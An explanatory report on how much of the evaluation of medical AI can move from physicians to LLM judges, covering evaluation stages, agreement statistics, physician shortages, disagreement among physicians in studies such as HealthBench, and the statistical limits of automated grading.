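# How far physicians can be removed from the evaluation of medical AI

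## What physicians do in evaluating medical AI, and why their time is short

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs or supports the tasks of health professionals, such as reading scans, suggesting diagnoses, answering patients' questions and writing clinical notes. Many of the newest systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. Someone has to check the quality of a system's output before a hospital relies on it and for as long as the hospital uses it. This work has mostly fallen to physicians, because it takes medical training to recognize that a diagnosis is unsound or that an omission from a letter could hurt someone. But physicians are scarce and expensive, and developers and hospitals now hand parts of the evaluation to other LLMs. The question is which parts can safely be done without a physician.

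A discharge summary tells a family doctor or clinic what happened to a patient in hospital and what should happen next. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries written by physicians at an academic hospital in Groningen with 292 that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced for the same patients from the notes in the hospital's record system. Two clinicians from a pool of eight read each pair without knowing which summary came from the model, and scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and the model's. The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both readers said yes to 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and both said no to nine of the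 model's summaries and none of the physicians'.

The totals were equal because the model's shorter summaries lost points for completeness but regained them for conciseness. Twenty of them scored 2 or less for completeness; ten of those left out the clinical course and nine left out the management plan. The readers also lacked the full patient record, so they could notice an implausible statement but not a false one that sounded right. Their report that they saw no invented facts is therefore weaker than it looks. Even with eight clinicians and a careful design, whether the summaries are judged good enough depends on what information the graders have and which question they answer.

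### The stages of evaluation

Grading is the most visible of the tasks physicians do in evaluating medical AI. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged medical LLMs, and proposed a three-phase workflow of planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. Physicians can contribute their judgment at seven points during these phases and later, once a system is in use: choosing cases, writing reference answers, writing rubrics, grading, settling disagreements, reviewing live output and approving use.

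The people who choose the cases determine which patients the results apply to. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a project on AI-written discharge summaries at Stanford, used 30 adult inpatients who had stayed between 2 and 14 days. The researchers set that range so that the cases would be representative and complex enough. Results from those 30 patients are weak evidence about someone who spent two months in intensive care. In the Groningen study, the hospital discharged 1,065 patients during the study week, but only 300 of them had a finalised physician's letter, and the researchers could not check whether those 300 resembled the rest.

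A reference answer is the answer, diagnosis or label that graders take as correct, and a full set of them makes an answer key. Writing a reference answer is clinical work. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists each posed a clinical question and wrote a 200–300-word answer with citations, as they would for a review article. Each specialist then read twenty answers, four to each of five other questions. A colleague had written one of the four, and three different LLMs had written the others. For each question, the specialists graded the answers against a rubric, chose a favourite and guessed which one a human had written. In this study the experts' answers were graded alongside the models' answers, but in many other evaluations graders use the expert's answer as the key for marking the models' answers.

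Someone also has to write the rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used the PDSQI-9, a rubric with nine attributes that they had developed earlier by a consensus procedure. They built it because the older instrument for judging physicians' notes did not cover hallucination, a typical LLM fault in which the model confidently states something that appears nowhere in the record. The wording of the criteria affects how much work grading takes. Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, replaced rating scales with precise yes/no questions for grading answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Agreement rose among both expert and non-expert graders, and grading took about half the time.

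Physicians then grade the answers. Across the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, evaluators judged 17 different qualities, including accuracy, currency, empathy, bias and likelihood of harm, mostly on Likert scales of agreement or quality. Checking a drug dose against a guideline is a very different task from deciding whether an answer shows enough empathy, and there is no reason to expect a machine to be equally good at both.

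Graders sometimes disagree, and researchers have to decide how to handle it. In Groningen, the two readers disagreed about whether to trust the summary in 34 of the 292 AI-written cases, and Mehri and colleagues reported the disagreement without resolving it. Other teams bring in a third physician, hold a discussion or take a middle value, as Croxford and colleagues did with the median of seven evaluators. A median is stable and easy to compute, but it hides the score of a single evaluator who noticed a danger the other six missed.

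The last two stages are monitoring a system in use and approving it for use. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes how staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London assess AI-written summaries of cancer patients in the live system, alongside an automated grader. Someone must also approve a system before it goes live and again whenever it changes. That decision can't be made from a score alone, because nine bad summaries in 292 may be tolerable in drafts that a physician will correct but not in letters sent without review.

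### Degrees of removal

Physicians can be removed from each stage to different degrees. They may check everything, a sample, only the cases that an automated filter flags as doubtful or risky (escalation), or nothing.

| Stage | Physician does all of it | Physician does part of it | No physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Picks each case | Sets criteria; software draws the cases | A model selects or invents cases |
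| Reference answers | Writes each answer | Corrects a model's drafts | A model's answer becomes the key |
| Rubrics | Writes each criterion | Edits criteria that a model drafts cheaply | A model writes the criteria |
| Grading | Grades every answer | Grades a sample, or the doubtful answers | A model grades everything |
| Disagreements | Reads every disputed answer | Reads disputes that bear on safety | A vote or an average decides |
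| Live output | Reads every output | Reads a sample, plus whatever sets off an alarm | Software monitors alone |
| Approving use | Weighs all the evidence in person | Decides on the strength of automated results | A score above a threshold suffices |

The stages also depend on one another. A model that grades ten thousand answers against criteria physicians wrote still applies their judgment indirectly. If a model also writes the criteria and the answer key, nobody with medical training has contributed to the result. So the number of hours physicians work on an evaluation matters less than which stages they work on. Escalation protects patients only from errors the filter flags, because physicians never see the dangerous answers it misses.

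### Evaluating a system and supervising a patient's care

Physicians who use AI also check its output as part of treating their own patients. This is supervision, which people often confuse with evaluation. Evaluators measure how a system performs over many cases in order to judge the system, while a supervising physician checks that a particular patient's letter is right before signing it. In Groningen, the same tool was even configured differently for the two. Editing was switched off during the evaluation to measure what the model produced unaided, but Mehri and colleagues note that clinicians must review and edit each draft in routine use.

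Good evaluation results do not by themselves reduce the supervising physician's workload. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, judged them about as good as their own and found no safety-critical problems. Review still took as long as before because the physicians remained responsible for what went out and so verified everything, which the paper calls an "accountability paradox". Three reviewers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but physicians would plausibly do the same wherever the law or the hospital holds the signatory liable. Even an accurate automated grader would not have saved these physicians time unless the rules on who must read the reports had also changed.

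Supervision also cannot replace evaluation. Nine summaries in 292 is about one in 32, so a physician who discharges five patients a week would see one that bad every six or seven weeks, and could hardly tell from experience whether the true rate was 1%, 3% or 6%. Checks also vary with the person doing them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the false entry, but the least experienced one left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the case shows that a physician's signature does not prove the errors in a draft were corrected.

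Other errors are harder to catch. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly favourable feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts, but one summary had changed a "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to a "severe" one. The difference can decide whether a patient has heart surgery, yet the sentence reads naturally with either word. A physician who already knows the patient may notice the error, but one who is using the summary to get to know the patient probably will not.

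When physicians correct an AI system's output, their corrections can also serve as data on the system. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions toward a common quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. These physicians had been told to edit, however. In a busy clinic, a draft may be lightly edited because it was good or because nobody read it closely.

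### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. In 2024 Tam and colleagues called proposals to use LLM judges problematic and expected human assessment to remain the gold standard for the near future. The practice spread nonetheless, and in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used it.

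To set up an AI judge, the designer first decides what form its verdict will take. The judge may score a single answer against a rubric, choose the better of two answers, check whether an answer is consistent with a reference, or attach a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The designer then writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. Croxford and colleagues gave their judge the same material as their physicians: instructions, the patient's original notes, the AI-written summary and the PDSQI-9 rubric. The rubric rates whether the summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized, each on a five-point scale, and records whether it contains stigmatizing language, yes or no. Some designers add a few graded examples to show the standard they want. Others let the system look up guidelines or drug references first, so that it checks facts against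 a source instead of what it retained from training.

The model returns text, usually a score and a short reason for each criterion, in a fixed format that a program can read. For one summary, the physicians' median score for synthesis, meaning how well the text draws separate facts together, was 2 out of 5. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for its "excellent synthesis of information". Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, gave it a 2. Its stated reason was that the summary grouped its statements loosely and did not rank the acute problems for the emergency physician who would read it. Both models have long since been superseded, but the example still shows that two models given the same prompt and rubric can produce opposite verdicts, each with a fluent justification. The printed reason may help a physician audit the score, but it does not prove that the model arrived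 at the score in that way.

Because a model can answer differently each time, designers often run the judge repeatedly and combine the results. Croxford and colleagues took the median of seven runs, to match their seven human evaluators. Designers can also combine several judges into an LLM jury. Voting and averaging can cancel out the quirks of a single model, but having the judges discuss their answers is riskier. When Croxford and colleagues had several models discuss a summary's organization, two of them rated its chronological order favorably and the group settled on a score of 5. A single o3-mini identified one event out of sequence and gave the summary a 3, matching the physicians' median.

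The last step is to compare the judge's grades with physicians' grades on the same answers. This step is easy to skip, but it matters because judges have known biases. Li and colleagues list biases toward whichever answer comes first, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. Shuffling the order of the answers, hiding their source and controlling their length all help, but a measure of agreement is still needed to show whether the judge's verdicts match those of physicians.

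### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two raters grade the same way, but it can mislead badly. Suppose a physician and an LLM judge grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail, and each passes 90.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Physician fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

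They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds excellent. But two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so would agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

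A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. If each had passed only half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are as well as on how well the raters judge, so one should be wary of comparing kappas between a set of mostly good answers and a mixed set.

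For safety, splitting the errors by direction is usually more useful. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the physician's verdicts count as correct, the judge in the table flagged 5 of 10 bad answers, a sensitivity of 50%, and passed 85 of 90 acceptable ones, a specificity of 94%. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the physician 90% of the time and have a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be 0. Sensitivity gives equal weight to all bad answers, however. Of the five that the judge passed, one may be a severe miss, an output that physicians consider dangerous but the other grader rates as safe, while the remaining four contain clumsy advice about diet.

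Scores on a scale need other measures of agreement. Weighted forms of kappa count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the variation between the texts under review with the variation between raters. Gwet's AC2, which Mehri and colleagues chose because their scores clustered at the top of the scale, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and falls much less when nearly everything passes. For the table above, the simple pass/fail version of Gwet's measure puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% and comes out at 0.88, twice the kappa. The Groningen readers' agreement of 0.87 on the AI-written summaries is a figure of this kind and is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.87. For the same judge and the same physicians, Croxford and colleagues report 0.83 on AC2 and 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected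 coefficient.

Reliability figures are also higher when they describe the average of several reviewers' ratings. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated answers about a German guideline on oral cancer, and their averaged ratings for clarity had an ICC of 0.74. By the standard conversion, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.48. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital, which on an ordinary day would be replacing or consulting a single reviewer.

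Sometimes only the order matters, as when a developer wants to know which of several systems is best. Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If physicians rank five systems and a judge produces the same order but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, even though the judge has picked the wrong winner. Rank correlation also ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that rates every answer one point too high still has a perfect rank correlation with physicians, but it may pass every answer they would have scored just below the passing mark.

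### The demand on physicians' time

All these measures need physicians' grades for comparison, and physicians are in short supply almost everywhere. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects in *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) that the United States will lack 141,160 full-time-equivalent physicians in 2038, equal to roughly one in seven of those now active. About 92 million Americans already live in areas with an official shortage of primary care, and rural areas face larger shortages. Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (2026) reports from the same projections that surgical specialties will be among the hardest hit. In a 2024 survey that HRSA cites, 49% of physicians described themselves as burned out, so many may have little spare time to grade chatbots.

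The shortage of doctors is much worse in poorer countries. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023 and needed another 7.1 million to reach a moderate level of universal health coverage, which requires at least 23.8 doctors per 10,000 people. High-income countries have 36.5 per 10,000, and the least developed group of countries has 3.8. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa together account for 5.1 million of the missing doctors.

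Health workers as a whole, including nurses, are also in short supply. The World Health Organization (WHO) projects a global shortage of 11 million by 2030, up from an earlier projection of 10 million, according to its *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*. WHO's African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained workers there had no job in 2024, according to WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026). The shortage is therefore partly one of paid posts, and money for evaluation could in principle employ some of these people. For the most part, though, the countries with the fewest doctors will also find it hardest to test whether an AI system suits their own patients. Nigeria, for example, has 1.7 doctors per 10,000 people, and a grader in Boston cannot easily judge whether advice fits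 a clinic in Kano.

Physicians also have to repeat their evaluations, because leading developers replace their models several times a year. Mehri and colleagues tested GPT-4o in April 2025, and by the time they published in April 2026, OpenAI had moved on to later models. The vendor of the hospital's record system selected and maintained the model, and the researchers could not substitute another. A hospital in that position may end up running a different system from the one it evaluated without realizing it.

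An evaluation of ten models on 500 cases produces 5,000 answers. If three physicians grade each answer, they make 15,000 judgments. Croxford and colleagues report that physicians took an average of ten minutes to grade a clinical summary, while their LLM judge took 22 seconds. At ten minutes each, the 15,000 judgments would take 2,500 hours, which is well over a year of work for one physician at 40 hours a week. If each of the ten developers released four versions a year, keeping the comparison current would take 10,000 hours annually. These totals exclude the time needed to write reference answers and settle disputes.

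The example is large but plausible. The German guideline evaluation used only 50 questions, but with six models and three repeats it produced 900 answers, and three reviewers supplied 2,700 ratings. Mallinar and colleagues found that yes/no criteria halved grading time, which would bring the 2,500 hours down to 1,250. Grading only a random tenth of the answers would instead bring them down to 250, but the results would be less precise and, more seriously, most rare errors would fall outside the sample.

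2,500 hours is very little for the 839,108 physicians who treat patients in the United States, so the national shortage does not by itself make such an evaluation impossible. The difficulty is the number of evaluations, since each hospital, specialty, language and use may need its own test. Few physicians are suited to grade any one test, and every hour they spend grading is time they could spend with patients. A company with a large budget can pay for those hours, but a district hospital that wants to know whether last week's update made its discharge letters worse probably cannot.

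### Why multiple-choice tests do not solve the problem

Developers have long tested medical models on multiple-choice questions from licensing examinations, which need no graders because a program can compare the model's answers with the key. The results are immediate, inexpensive and the same whoever runs the program, and few tests work better as a first screen for medical knowledge. A model that fails is unlikely to be worth a physician's time.

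Passing a multiple-choice exam is much weaker evidence, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and listed the right answer among a few wrong ones. A physician on a ward must decide what to ask and what to ignore. Li and colleagues observe that fixed-answer formats do not fully capture the ambiguity and variation of real practice. These formats also cannot reveal the faults found in the discharge summaries and chart reviews, such as an omitted management plan or an invented splint. The gap between exams and practice widens with agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps such as ordering tests and consulting records. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of agents must cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. An exam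 that scored only the final diagnosis would give full marks to an agent that ordered three needless biopsies to reach it. Even exams still need physicians to write the questions and keep the answer key in line with changing guidelines.

Older automatic measures for free text fail for a related reason. BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers devised for machine translation and summarization, score a text by the words it shares with a reference. The AI-written summaries in Groningen averaged 124 words. If one of that length said "severe" instead of "moderate", 123 words would still match, so the score would hardly change even though the patient's condition would appear much worse. A correct summary in different words may score poorly. Distinguishing such errors from harmless rewording requires a grader that can follow what the text means, and for now that is either a physician or another language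 model.

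## How far physicians agree with one another

The agreement ceiling is the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with physicians about as often, but the strength of that defense depends on how high the ceiling is. A judge that matches physicians who give the same verdict on 95 answers in 100 has met a demanding standard, but if physicians agree on only 60, a judge can match that rate and still be wrong about many answers.

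Physicians disagreed with one another before they began evaluating AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on atypia, a borderline finding. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for major depression.

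### Disputed grades in HealthBench

HealthBench is a large dataset for evaluating medical AI. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the part in which several physicians graded the same material, which contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one AI answer in a conversation with one of 34 criteria, and physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. They disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases.

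Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and if all of them did, the dispute rate would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that divides the variation in marks among the physician, the criterion and whatever is left. Differences in how strict physicians are accounted for just 2.4%, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case.

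That 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. The model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad answers. The dispute rate gives a rough estimate of the share due to disagreement. For pairs of yes/no marks, the average variance within a case is half the dispute rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement over the same answer therefore still accounts for roughly 60% of all the variation, and real differences between answers account for most of the other 20 or so percentage points of the remainder. The criterion explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

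Physicians disagree most often about borderline answers, and can apparently recognise plainly good or plainly bad ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the marks were favourable, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same marks determine both an answer's quality and whether physicians split on it. The pattern was weaker but still present when the analysts left the case in question out of the quality estimate.

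In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations. The labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove, such as that caused by a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds of dispute, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
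| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only in the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some that more information could remove | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians did not disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps they can agree that an answer should acknowledge the uncertainty, whereas a missing detail leaves each of them to imagine a different patient. Yet these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes, and no other feature explained much more. A model given the full text of each case could not tell disputed cases from undisputed ones. This evidence suggests that a hospital would struggle to identify contentious answers in advance and send only those to a second physician.

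The main weakness of the data is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When the two disagreed, the data can't show whether the profession is evenly divided or one physician made a mistake. Agreement between two graders doesn't establish consensus either. If physicians at large would split 80 to 20 on an answer, two chosen at random will still agree 68% of the time. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often these graders would have contradicted themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but this test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received.

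### How the ceiling moves with the task

Experts agreed much less when they had to choose the better of two texts. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine gave four medical experts 246 pairs of AI-written summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and online consultations. For each pair, the experts chose the better summary or declared a tie. All four agreed on 19.2% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54.0%. If they had chosen at random among the three options, all four would have agreed on about 4% of pairs and at least three on about 33%. Average kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five sets of texts and was highest for summaries of structured, factual answers.

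Physicians agree more when they grade against specific yes/no criteria. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers from 11 models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria for each case. One group had 90 members, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45 members, who were more senior. The researchers measured agreement on the 82,500 decisions both groups made using macro-F1. This measure scores agreement on "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two, so that the more common mark does not dominate. Agreement averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

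Both groups marked about half the criteria as met, so 0.772 corresponds to roughly 77% raw agreement and a kappa near 0.54. Raw agreement in HealthBench was almost the same, but kappa was about 0.36. However, the Chinese figure compares groups, so it gives little indication of how much two individuals within a group would differ.

Some of the disputes were about whether an answer was explicit enough. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had chest tightness on exertion, near-fainting and raised blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6's answer named the likely problems and warning signs but left several practical instructions implicit or general. Agreement between the groups on that answer was only 0.253, compared with 0.921 on a different model's answer to the same case. Zheng and colleagues trace the difference to criteria that required explicit steps, such as saying when to seek emergency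 care or warning against adjusting one's own drugs. Some physicians accepted broad advice as meeting these criteria and others did not. Explicit steps matter because a frightened patient may not work out an instruction that a doctor finds obvious.

Clinicians were similarly split over what counts as acceptable in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026). Fifteen Australian-trained clinicians rated 250 outputs, most of them AI-written, on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy. The outputs covered public health questions, images and videos, pharmacy education and cancer specialists' letters. The clinicians used a four-point scale with no neutral middle, plus a "not applicable" option. Pairs of clinicians chose the same option 30.8–53.4% of the time, depending on the kind of material.

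Agreement rose to 59.3–79.6% when the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", so much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians felt. But in a fifth to two-fifths of comparisons, one clinician still approved where the other disapproved or thought the question did not apply.

Physicians agree more when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians separately marked AI answers to the same 200 flashcard questions with the accepted answer in view, and mean kappa between pairs was 0.612. When the same physicians rated how hard the questions were, with no key, they reached only 0.208 on a similar coefficient. At the top of the range, *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 between two physicians applying detailed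 criteria, and treats that as the upper bound for an automated grader. There is thus no single "physician level" for an automated judge to reach, since a score of 0.77 would have equalled the physicians in ClinConsensus but fallen well short of those in LiveMedBench.

### Is the disagreement noise?

If physicians disagree at random, a machine that applies one standard every time might grade better than they do. Borgohain and Mariathas take their terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between strict and lenient judges. Pattern noise occurs when individuals react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise occurs when the same person judges the same case differently on another day. HealthBench shows little level noise. Occasion noise could be large. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists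 who looked again at biopsies with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Running an LLM judge repeatedly can average out most of its own occasion noise.

The finding about medical uncertainty also gives some support to this view. If the disputes came mainly from rival schools of medical thought, they should have been more common where the medicine was unsettled.

But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example by passing vague emergency advice every time. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about an earlier evaluation, in which the reliability of an LLM jury (0.47) slightly exceeded that of clinicians (0.43). They attribute the difference to the jury's greater self-consistency rather than to better judgment. A lenient LLM judge also affects more results than a lenient physician, because it grades every answer and the physician grades only some.

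There is also good evidence that some disagreement is clinically informative. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that mental health experts rating AI replies reached an intraclass correlation of only 0.269 and disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Their agreement on whether a reply kept to proper boundaries was worse than chance. When one expert scored a reply high, others tended to score it low, which random error does not explain. The experts held different views of how far an AI system should go with a person in distress, so an average of their scores may describe a position that none of them holds.

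*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) gives a starker example. Clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This happened in about 63 of the 229 disagreements (27.5%). Settling on the category between them, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", would have recorded a judgment that neither clinician had made.

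A tie-breaking vote can also hide disagreement. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, two reviewers reached consensus in 60.6% of evaluations and a third settled the rest. Potential harm was among the hardest matters to agree on. The final scores marked two responses as potentially harmful, but they don't show how many others one reviewer had considered harmful and been outvoted on.

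Physicians can also decline to judge. Philipp and colleagues let their graders abstain when they lacked the expertise, and the physicians did so more often on questions they found hard. Their abstentions helped identify answers that someone with other training should have reviewed. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, so their more complete sets of grades gave little of this information.

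Noise seems to be a reasonable explanation when one physician answers "agree" and another "strongly agree", but it is dangerous to assume noise when they split over whether a reply could kill someone. Many disagreements fall between these extremes, and the existing data don't show whether they are noise. Researchers could test this by showing physicians the same cases again some weeks later. If physicians reverse themselves about as often as they contradict their colleagues, most of the disagreement is noise and averaging will help. If they each stick to their original verdict, the disagreement is real and someone has to settle it on its merits.

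### Why matching physicians is weak evidence of safety

Suppose two physicians grade 1,000 answers as acceptable or not and, as in HealthBench, disagree on 225 and agree on 775. A judge must side with one of them on each disputed answer, so it will match each physician on about half of these, or 112. To match each physician on 775 answers in total, it needs only about 663 more matches from the 775 answers on which the physicians agreed. The judge can therefore contradict both physicians on about 112 answers they agreed on and still agree with each of them as often as they agree with each other.

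A third physician with the same rate of agreement would also be the odd one out on about 112 answers. The ceiling describes what one ordinary physician achieves alone, and medicine uses second opinions partly because that is not always enough. The harm to patients depends on which 112 answers they are. The agreement figure is the same whether they are scattered over trivial points, which would do little harm, or are all missed emergencies, which would make the judge unusable.

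The summarisation study shows how undemanding such a comparison can be. GPT-4, a long-superseded model, matched the majority of three experts on 46.95% of pairs, and the expert left out of each majority matched it on 45.1%. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that GPT-4 approximates human-level consistency, but that level was below 50%. They also report that GPT-4 agreed with at least one of the four experts 83% of the time. Given how the experts' choices were spread, a judge picking at random would have done so between 60% and 76% of the time.

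On the three simpler sets of texts, GPT-4 agreed with people who had no medical training on 64% of pairs and with the expert majority on 51%. When it sided with the lay readers against the experts, it often favoured fluency or surface detail, while the experts had put clinical fidelity first. A judge can therefore match the experts' own level of agreement and still consistently favour fluent prose.

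Disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score. HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, and physicians compared with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas reasonably argue that the model is therefore not to blame for the whole shortfall, but this gives no assurance about the errors that are its own. A more informative test would report results separately for answers on which several physicians agreed, especially those they agreed were dangerous, because disagreement cannot excuse a grader's mistakes there.

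### What better cases and consensus panels can repair

Supplying missing facts is the most promising way to reduce disagreement among physicians. In the labelled part of HealthBench, physicians disagreed on about 19% of cases. If adding the missing facts lowered the disagreement rate in the affected cases to that of the others, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody has added the facts and had physicians grade the cases again, and conversations with missing facts may be contentious for other reasons too.

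Filling in the missing details in every case would also make the test less like practice, where patients leave things out and a good answer often begins by asking about them. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context had the highest dispute rate of any group, at 30.0%. For cases that test this skill, it is better to leave the gap in and have the criterion state how a good answer should handle it, such as which question to ask and what advice to give in the meantime. The diabetes case suggests the same remedy for implicit advice. Someone should decide before grading starts whether "seek care if symptoms worsen" is enough or the answer has to name the symptoms.

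Meetings between graders can settle such points. Of the 15 clinicians in the OMNI study, 13 found an introductory meeting with worked examples helpful, although Cornelisse and colleagues did not measure whether it raised agreement. They recommend holding such meetings before grading, and using consensus or adjudication afterwards where the purpose calls for it. Discussion works best on matters of fact, because one grader may have overlooked a line in the source that a colleague can point out. When Chen and colleagues checked summaries for false statements, four annotators reviewed them together and resolved their differences through discussion.

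A panel is less able to resolve a difference in values, such as how much risk to accept before sending a patient to an emergency department. It can adopt a rule, which a hospital may well need, but members who defer to a senior colleague may still disagree. Physicians should therefore grade alone before they meet, and the evaluators should keep the original grades alongside the agreed one. Statistical methods can then use the disagreement, and anyone who later investigates an injury can see whether a physician had warned of it.

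## How many physician labels an automated grader can replace

When physicians have time to grade only a sample of a system's answers, an LLM judge can grade all of them. Statistical theory shows how to combine the two sets of grades and how many physician labels the judge can save. The basic theory assumes that physicians' labels are correct, which is generous given how often physicians disagree. Even under that assumption, the judge saves fewer labels than the low price of automated grades suggests.

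Collecting more automated grades does not correct a systematic error in the judge. Suppose that 4% of a system's answers are bad, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Among a million answers, 40,000 are bad, and the judge flags 32,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 48,000 of the 960,000 acceptable answers. The estimated failure rate is therefore 8%, twice the true rate, with a sampling error of only about 0.05 percentage points. Grading another million answers would reduce the sampling error but leave the estimate near 8%.

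The same judge overstates failure rates below 20% and understates those above. It also makes improvements look smaller. If a new version of the system cut its failure rate from 4% to 2%, the judge's figure would fall from 8% to 6.5%, so a halving would look like a drop of less than a fifth.

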